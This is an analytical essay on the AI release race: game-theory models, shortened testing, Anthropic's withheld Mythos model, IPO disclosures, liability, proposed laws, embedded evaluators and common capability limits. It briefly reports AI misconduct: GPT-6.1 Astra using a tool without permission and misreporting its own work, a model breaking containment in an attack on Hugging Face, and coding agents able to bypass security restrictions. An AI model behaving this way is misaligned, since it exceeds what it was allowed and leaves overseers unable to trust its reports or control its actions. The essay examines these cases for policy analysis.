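In these examples, more teams and more enmity always raise the danger. The teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, which is the paper's most surprising result. But at the lower level of enmity, they are safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own, so more information does not always raise the danger. When the teams know everyone's capability, the danger depends on how close the race is. With an enmity of 0.5, a leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 if its lead is 0.4, but 0.1 if its lead is 0.05.

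A commercial launch differs from this race because a rival's release doesn't end the market, the loser can catch up, and safety work sometimes makes a product better. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) finds that, in its model, developers who ignore safety tend to win when somebody can dominate a field quickly, which leaves society worse off. In a longer race, accidents and penalties have time to set back careless developers. Under some conditions in the model, society would gain if developers took more risks, so a rule that slowed every race equally could do harm.

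In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other to do so, when they all gain more from cooperation, when a company loses less by cooperating alone, when it gains less by defecting alone, and when mutual defection is worse. All of these conditions except trust change a payoff in the release game. In the version where both outcomes are stable, if a company that waits alone gets 2.5 instead of 2, it should wait when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will, instead of one in two. Loyal customers could raise the payoff by that much, as could joint safety research that shortens the wait. Askell and her colleagues also recommend correcting exaggerated beliefs about what rivals are doing, because a company that wrongly expects a race can start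 one.

### How long a lead lasts

If the models are right, companies will find it hardest to wait when they are close together, and they are very close. The median lead on an index of AI capabilities kept by Epoch AI, a research institute, has lasted about seven weeks. A developer that takes the lead and then delays its next model by six weeks could use up most of that time.

This is the best outside measurement of the pressure, but an index built from benchmark scores does not show how fast customers leave. PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* argues that switching remains difficult even as benchmark leads fade. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, is built into its customers' software and compliance systems, so a company won't replace it just because a rival scores two points higher. But Anthropic warned investors that many of its largest customers had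 no long-term contract and could reduce their purchases or stop buying, according to Dagens PS' *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*.

Amodei estimates that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, Freedom Bunker reports. He called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. Cheaper competitors may trail by less than that 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI found that open models are about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

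AI companies launched models in quick succession in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Two weeks later, three sources said that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its stock market listing to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei had called for a slower pace, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

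Anthropic said its launch was consistent with Amodei's essay because he wanted to slow down models able to fully automate AI research, not the models available at the time. That is a fair reading of the policy, but it leaves a company free to compete at full speed until it decides that its next model belongs in the more dangerous class. The sequence of launches doesn't show that anybody skipped a test, because a company can keep a tested model ready and choose when to release it.

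### Shorter tests at OpenAI

The evidence that competition has shortened testing comes mostly from people who worked on the tests. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* that OpenAI had compressed its main safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Some staff had felt pressured to hurry, and the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI launched the model the day before Google's annual developer conference. The company said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

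In April 2025, the Financial Times article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported a broader change. Staff and outside testers said they now had days to examine new models, rather than the months they once had. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, and one said that they discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. For o3, some testers had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, and that it tested most thoroughly where a model could cause a catastrophe.

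OpenAI's reply may be partly right, since software can run in an afternoon tests that once took a team several weeks. But faster software doesn't shorten the time a skilled person needs to learn what a new model can do, and this is apparently how people found the problems in GPT-4. Neither report shows that the shorter tests missed a serious fault. Both rely heavily on unnamed sources, although the first also quotes people by name, and OpenAI disputed neither timetable in detail.

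These reports shouldn't be taken as a description of OpenAI in late 2026. The company spent four weeks tightening its controls on GPT-6 Astra between its first warning of a Critical rating and the rollout, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company under competitive pressure can evidently still stop when it finds something alarming enough, but short tests make it less likely to find such problems.

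### What holding back Mythos cost

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the general public is the best-documented case of a company giving up a competitive advantage by delaying a release. *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026) reports Amodei's account that the company had planned to release the model in February 2026 but spent another four months building safeguards. He judged that the delay had probably used up much of its lead of several months.

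Amodei also addressed the theory that Anthropic was protecting itself from rivals who might train their own models on Mythos' answers. He said he didn't regard such copying as a serious commercial threat and was more worried that a copy would have the dangerous abilities without the safeguards. One would expect him to say this whether or not the theory were true, so his statement is little evidence either way.

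The size of Mythos Preview's lead is easier to check, because R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* reproduces the scores that Anthropic published in April. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, Mythos Preview scored 77.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.2, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic was selling at the time, scored 53.4. Anthropic was competing in programming, its most important market, with a model that scored below both rivals while it withheld one that scored at least 20 points above them. On graduate-level science questions the lead was tiny, at 94.5 to Gemini's 94.3.

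Other comparisons make the lead look smaller. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, placed Mythos on Epoch AI's index and concluded that the model had moved Claude from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, questioned whether the calculation meant anything. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi said he thought the comparison was meaningful, but that Claude models usually do worse on that index than in practice. All three relied on Anthropic's own results, since few outsiders had access to the model.

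Rivals kept releasing and developing models after Anthropic announced the restriction. Meta released Muse Spark the next day, 8 April. On an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, it scored 52, one point behind Opus 4.6 and five behind GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI was preparing a larger model, code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, said would be better at solving "much harder problems", according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*.

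Anthropic would have given up less by holding Mythos back if it lacked the capacity to serve everyone anyway. R&D World gives some evidence of a capacity shortage. In early April the company stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions in certain outside tools, and a manager explained that capacity was a resource it had to manage. Its website had been available 98.73 percent of the time over 90 days, or about 27 hours of downtime. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, so it would probably have had to ration a larger one or charge so much that few people would have used it.

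The sales figures also show no obvious loss from the hold. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026, most of which fell within the hold. Growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter, after a version of Mythos had gone on general sale. Sales might have grown faster in the spring with Mythos, and the autumn slowdown had other possible causes. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions unpopular Opus models, customers' objections to how Anthropic retains data from Fable, and the launch of Astra.

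Amodei's claim is therefore plausible, but nobody outside the company has measured the sacrifice. Anthropic almost certainly gave up several months in which it could have sold the best programming model to some customers. That could have cost it billions of dollars or very little, depending on how much computing power it had to spare, which only Anthropic knows.

### What Anthropic told investors

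Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It is a more useful source than an essay in one respect, because a company can be sued for misleading investors. Yeni Şafak reports that the prospectus warns that safety measures might make Anthropic's models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Anthropic also said that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, and that the rest of the industry might not take similar precautions, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

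Companies list risk factors for everything that might go wrong, not just what they expect to happen, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic considered the cost of delay worth disclosing, but its warnings don't indicate how large it expected the cost to be.

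More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first 26 weeks and rivals keep to their own schedules, a six-week delay could take away up to 23 percent of that period. The company's overall loss would be proportionally smaller, because customers would keep paying for the older model while they wait.

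However, Anthropic has to keep paying its costs while it delays a model. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which Yeni Şafak calculates as nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about $800 million a week. These contracts make a long delay more frightening for Anthropic's managers than for those at a company that could cut its spending.

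A delay of a few weeks would not threaten Anthropic's survival. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. At the third quarter's rate it took in roughly $1.3 billion a week, so even six weeks without revenue would have cost it less than $8 billion. A rich developer that says it can't wait must mean that it can't risk falling behind. Anthropic evidently worries about that. As thezvi reads the prospectus, the company plans to have AI improve AI, expects to lose to rivals if it fails, and won't slow down much unless the whole industry does.

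Anthropic's investors have limited power over when it releases a model. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the directors. Shareholders who dislike a delay can sell their shares, but they can't replace the managers who ordered it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less for this reason.

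So far there is little sign that investors penalize companies for caution. AI shares fell sharply after Amodei's September essay, according to Dagens PS, but he was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Estimates of Anthropic's value dropped from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion before the prospectus came out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* says this happened within a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an investor event, while Yeni Şafak dates the higher figure to mid-August. Neither account attributes the drop to a safety delay. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November after telling investors that it had postponed a training run. Its shares then rose on the day of the November essay, although index funds were also buying them.

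### Pressures in favour of waiting

In the release game, waiting is the better choice for a developer that has to pay for enough of the harm its release causes. Liability is the most direct way to make it pay. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people could sue it over harm its models cause. It also warned that faults might appear only after launch and force it to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Anthropic had already experienced some of this when Claude Fable 5 was suspended.

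Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose a release carries a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage, for an expected harm of $5 billion. A developer that could pay at most $130 billion would expect to pay only $1.3 billion, and the victims would bear the rest. Insurance can't close the gap if no insurer will sell enough of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it insufficient without regulation, and Zvi Mowshowitz agrees on thezvi that liability alone leaves companies with the wrong incentives.

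Reputation gives a company another reason to be careful, but part of the damage from an accident spreads to its rivals. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If a rival's accident would hurt a company equally whether or not the company delayed its own release, the risk of that accident gives it no reason to delay. It does give the company a reason to want its rival to be careful, and to support rules that bind them both.

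Customers can push developers toward delay or against it. Many businesses would rather wait for a reliable model than get an unreliable one sooner, and the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra would have annoyed anyone who used it for real work. But some customers punish restraint. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or look elsewhere. The dispute was about restrictions on use rather than a delayed release, but a manager considering a delay might still worry that caution would drive customers away.

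Employees may be harder to ignore, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, publicly agreed with him. One resignation doesn't change a release date, but a company that expected to lose a whole team over a launch would have to take that into account.

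### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei believes that a careful company can use such pressures to change its rivals' behaviour. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a developer that publishes its safety methods and adopts responsible practices will attract better staff, and its competitors will copy it to avoid losing employees. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

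In the release game, he is trying to raise the payoff for a company that waits while its rival releases. If caution attracts talented people and trusting customers, that payoff may be 4 instead of 2. Waiting would then beat releasing against a rival that releases, since releasing would yield only 3. But as in the original game, each company would still prefer to release if it expected the other to wait, so one would probably wait while the other took the market. For both to wait, the reward for caution would also have to make up for the extra sales a company wins by releasing alone.

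Amodei concedes that while a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practices with more force, being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing towards both safer practices and superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He also cites a footnote in which Amodei says the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic could set an example from second place and do less to accelerate everyone else.

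The evidence for the strategy comes mainly from Amodei. He says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, but he doesn't name a practice that a competitor adopted because of them or say how often this happened. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits cite a safety practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other companies to overestimate how much the practice matters to candidates.

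Some copying between companies is visible to outsiders. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and in 2026 it followed Anthropic in promising to give embedded evaluators access. Big Technology noted in April that OpenAI also planned to limit a cybersecurity product to a few partners, though OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic's marketing as much as its caution.

Most of these practices cost a developer few sales. Delay can cost more, so it is a harder test of the Race to the Top theory, and the evidence is mixed. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors had not stopped, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. It later restricted Mythos anyway, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five months after that. However, OpenAI had found a serious fault in its own model and did not say it was following Anthropic's example.

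## Laws and agreements that could make rivals wait too

In the release game, each company gains 1 by releasing early, whatever its rival does. If early release carried a penalty of more than 1, both companies would do better to wait, and neither would have to trust the other. Few AI laws contain such a penalty. Most require companies to disclose what they know about a model's risks but leave the release decision to them.

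### What existing rules require

A *duty to publish* requires a developer to disclose its test results or safety procedures. A *duty to assess* requires it to study a model's risks before release. A *duty to withhold* forbids it to release a model whose risk is too high, and a *duty to obtain permission* forbids release until a regulator agrees. The last two differ when officials are slow. A developer with only a duty to withhold can release a model it believes is safe, leaving officials to catch any mistake afterwards, whereas one that needs permission must keep the model in-house until the regulator decides.

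| Rule | Main duty | What it could do about a model with a known fault |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce risks | Regulators can order the company to restrict or withdraw the model |
| Safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Withhold | A signatory can't go ahead unless it judges the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Publish | The company must disclose its assessment and follow its own framework |
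| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Publish | Much the same as SB 53, from January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Publish | Disclosure could warn customers and researchers |
| White House accord | None in law; promises outside assessment | An outside assessor could find the fault and report it |

None of these rules requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these requirements up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, which is a risk-limit rule, but each company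 writes its own criteria.

Suppose OpenAI had wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra despite knowing that it overstepped its instructions. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of a model, so OpenAI would have had to explain why this fault didn't make that risk too high. It might have succeeded, since using a tool without permission falls far short of escaping human control.

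SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments when they release a new model. If a company promises in its framework to hold back a model, breaking that promise is illegal. But the company can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. It can also leave its strictest promises out of the framework that the state can enforce. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

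The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Anthropic, with recent sales of roughly $1.3 billion a week, takes in that much in about eight minutes. A 3 percent fine under the EU's law would be $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue. Of these laws, only the EU's carries a penalty large enough to change a big developer's decisions.

New York nearly banned large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 included this ban, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped it and brought the law close to SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei classes both laws, along with Illinois' SB 315, as transparency legislation. He writes that Anthropic supported all three because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and disclosure would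 produce the evidence for stricter laws later. By June 2026, he thought that evidence was available.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so nobody could use it to stop a company from releasing a model its evaluators had criticised.

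Eight states suing OpenAI want a judge to forbid further testing of advanced models until adequate safeguards exist, Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In November, California filed a suit that cites 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The order the eight states want would be far stricter than any of the laws above, but it would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could use the time to overtake it.

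### Bills that would let the government block a model

Members of Congress have drafted several bills that would go further than the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published in June 2026. It would have required large developers to disclose a model's risks before releasing it and to hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. The two representatives later introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*.

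Amodei's June essay had called for a similar power. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests, and proposed that qualified third parties test each model for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block any model the tests showed to be unacceptably dangerous.

In October, Politico obtained a much more cautious draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and the bill would bar every other agency from halting one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent danger to it within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The developer could pay them, as long as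 the payment didn't depend on the result.

Six weeks later, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, which differ from the draft bill in several ways. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they began to train it or use it internally, have it tested by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to improve later ones. Common Dreams summarises the last principle as requiring companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

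| | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| When the government could block a model | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | "An unacceptable risk to the public" |
| Who decides | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, through a defined administrative process |
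| What it could block | Release and internal use | Release, internal use and frontier training |
| State laws | Overrides those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | States could go further in most areas |
| Wait before a model helps build its successors | Not included | 60 to 90 days at first |

The draft's high threshold would make it nearly useless against an ordinary known fault. To block GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work, officials would have had to persuade a judge that the model was about to cause a disaster. Under Amodei's principles, they could have argued that the risk was unacceptable, though a real bill would have to define "unacceptable".

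Mowshowitz complains that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to such criticism that the draft requires a company to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the attack. But because the attack did little damage, a judge might well have refused to halt the model.

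Cimino said courts should have a role because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He wanted judges to apply a meaningful standard, but not one so high that the government never uses the power when it should. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to take a model offline first and argue about it later, because the harm from some AI accidents could be permanent. He points out that even workplace-safety officials can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

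In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, who called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, especially in its emergency shutdown power. Bullock allowed that a weaker power makes some sense if one expects a president to use it against a company he dislikes. Anthropic had reason to expect that, since the administration had already banned it from the Pentagon and suspended two of its models.

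Cimino said that Anthropic was still working out whether the pacing ideas could become law, and that it would revise the section on state laws. Amodei's November principles are consistent with this explanation. But a company gives up little by publishing strong principles, so the October draft is better evidence of the terms Anthropic would have accepted from Congress.

### OpenAI's common limits

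In an essay of 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an industry standard instead of a law. He asked developers to agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing a limit is that developers have a replacement for today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

The limits would rest partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity, which is lower for better models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve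 open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

This would let companies set a limit before anyone had identified the danger. But Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total score of 760. A model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens scores 0.76 per token, while one that uses 1,200 scores 0.63. The second model would appear to have passed through Pachocki's danger zone. Companies could correct for this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead, but they would also need common test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its private code.

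A more serious weakness, which Pachocki himself acknowledges, is that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous product. Perplexity also wouldn't identify faults like those in GPT-6.1 Astra, whose base model OpenAI hoped to reuse, because a faulty model and its repaired successor might predict text equally well.

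On 30 November, the day Amodei published his principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed a version of the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. Developers would also have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor a model. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind, and said its own September pause had hurt its competitive position.

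OpenAI's proposal that large AI companies agree on common limits addresses the right problem, but it doesn't yet bind anyone. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) noted that Pachocki had not named the first limit or a date for it, and that no agreement had been signed. A developer can support a limit in principle and still object to any number that would stop its next model.

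### How outsiders could verify a hold

If companies agree to wait, each needs to know that the others are waiting too. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is selling a withheld model to a few customers or using it to build the next one, but its access records and computing use might reveal this.

Evaluators working inside the company could inspect both. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. METR had already reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments from outside. In a 2025 review, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff, but Anthropic chose what to show it.

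The arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 goes further. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing what they cover. This right matters because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence on the pace of the company's research.

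Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. They could speak to some technical staff and examine internal code and documents, but only while accompanied and on computers that never left the building. They found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring and a possible way for its coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.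 OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

OpenAI signed longer agreements in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement at OpenAI for a team of six, which can publicly explain the limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. These studies are useful, but each is limited to a defined subject. thezvi argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the access an employee has.

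Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He is probably right about a full audit, because a large company produces far more documents than six people can read. Checking whether a company is withholding one model is a smaller job, but evaluators would need the right to publish their findings without the company's approval, which only some of these agreements provide.

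The companies still choose their evaluators, and could prefer agreeable ones. Cimino said Anthropic was considering ways to prevent such "evaluator shopping". A regulator could assign evaluators from an approved list and pay them from a fee on developers.

### Would the rules favour big companies?

According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that large developers can afford many lawyers and will write the rules to suit themselves. The October draft gives his argument some support, since a company that the bill would regulate had proposed strict limits on the government's power to halt its models.

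A law can exempt small companies. The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan applied only to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends regulating large developers as businesses, as American law does in finance and insurance, instead of regulating particular models or uses. A start-up that builds on somebody else's model would then have few new duties. Large companies can still influence the law, but these limits make it harder for them to use it against smaller rivals.

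Le Pogam also complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. This overstates the case, because Amodei asked in June for protections against political favouritism and in November for a defined process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. He also concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. The suspension of Fable 5 shows how disruptive an improvised order can be, even when it responds to a real danger.

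Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, doubts that any process could avoid disputed judgments, because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature. He still supports giving officials the blocking power because he thinks they are more likely than companies to weigh the risks in the public's interest. Either could misjudge the risks, but the company has billions of dollars at stake in the decision. Officials could limit the damage from their mistakes by giving written reasons and letting each order expire within a few weeks unless a court renewed it.

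### Could an agreement to wait be illegal?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they sell. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to keep new models off the market until January, customers could claim that the companies had conspired to limit supply. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

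A safety motive may not protect an agreement between rivals from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its restrictions on bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected that justification.

A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid most of the antitrust difficulty, because the companies would be following the law instead of an agreement among themselves. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from antitrust law. Without either measure, companies are probably on safer legal ground agreeing on how to measure a danger than on when to launch. Each could then announce its own limit and decide whether to follow a rival's example.

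### Developers abroad

A joint delay in the United States would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei argues that American companies have enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls can help preserve it. His argument is persuasive for a short delay. If Chinese models are six months behind, a six-week delay would leave more than four months of the lead even if all American progress stopped, and research can continue while a finished model is held back. Foreign companies might still win some customers. The EU's rules also apply to them when they sell models in Europe, though regulators would struggle to stop people from downloading open weights.

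The objection is much stronger if safety requires years of delay. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks it does, and that the American lead is far too short to allow such a delay. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the group thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

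The group has estimated the delays that some of Amodei's measures would cause. Waiting 60 to 90 days before letting each new model help with research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept it up throughout. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime. These are median results from the group's own model, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high.

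Lifland did not estimate the effect of withholding a finished model from customers, but withholding it would presumably gain little time if staff kept using the model for research.
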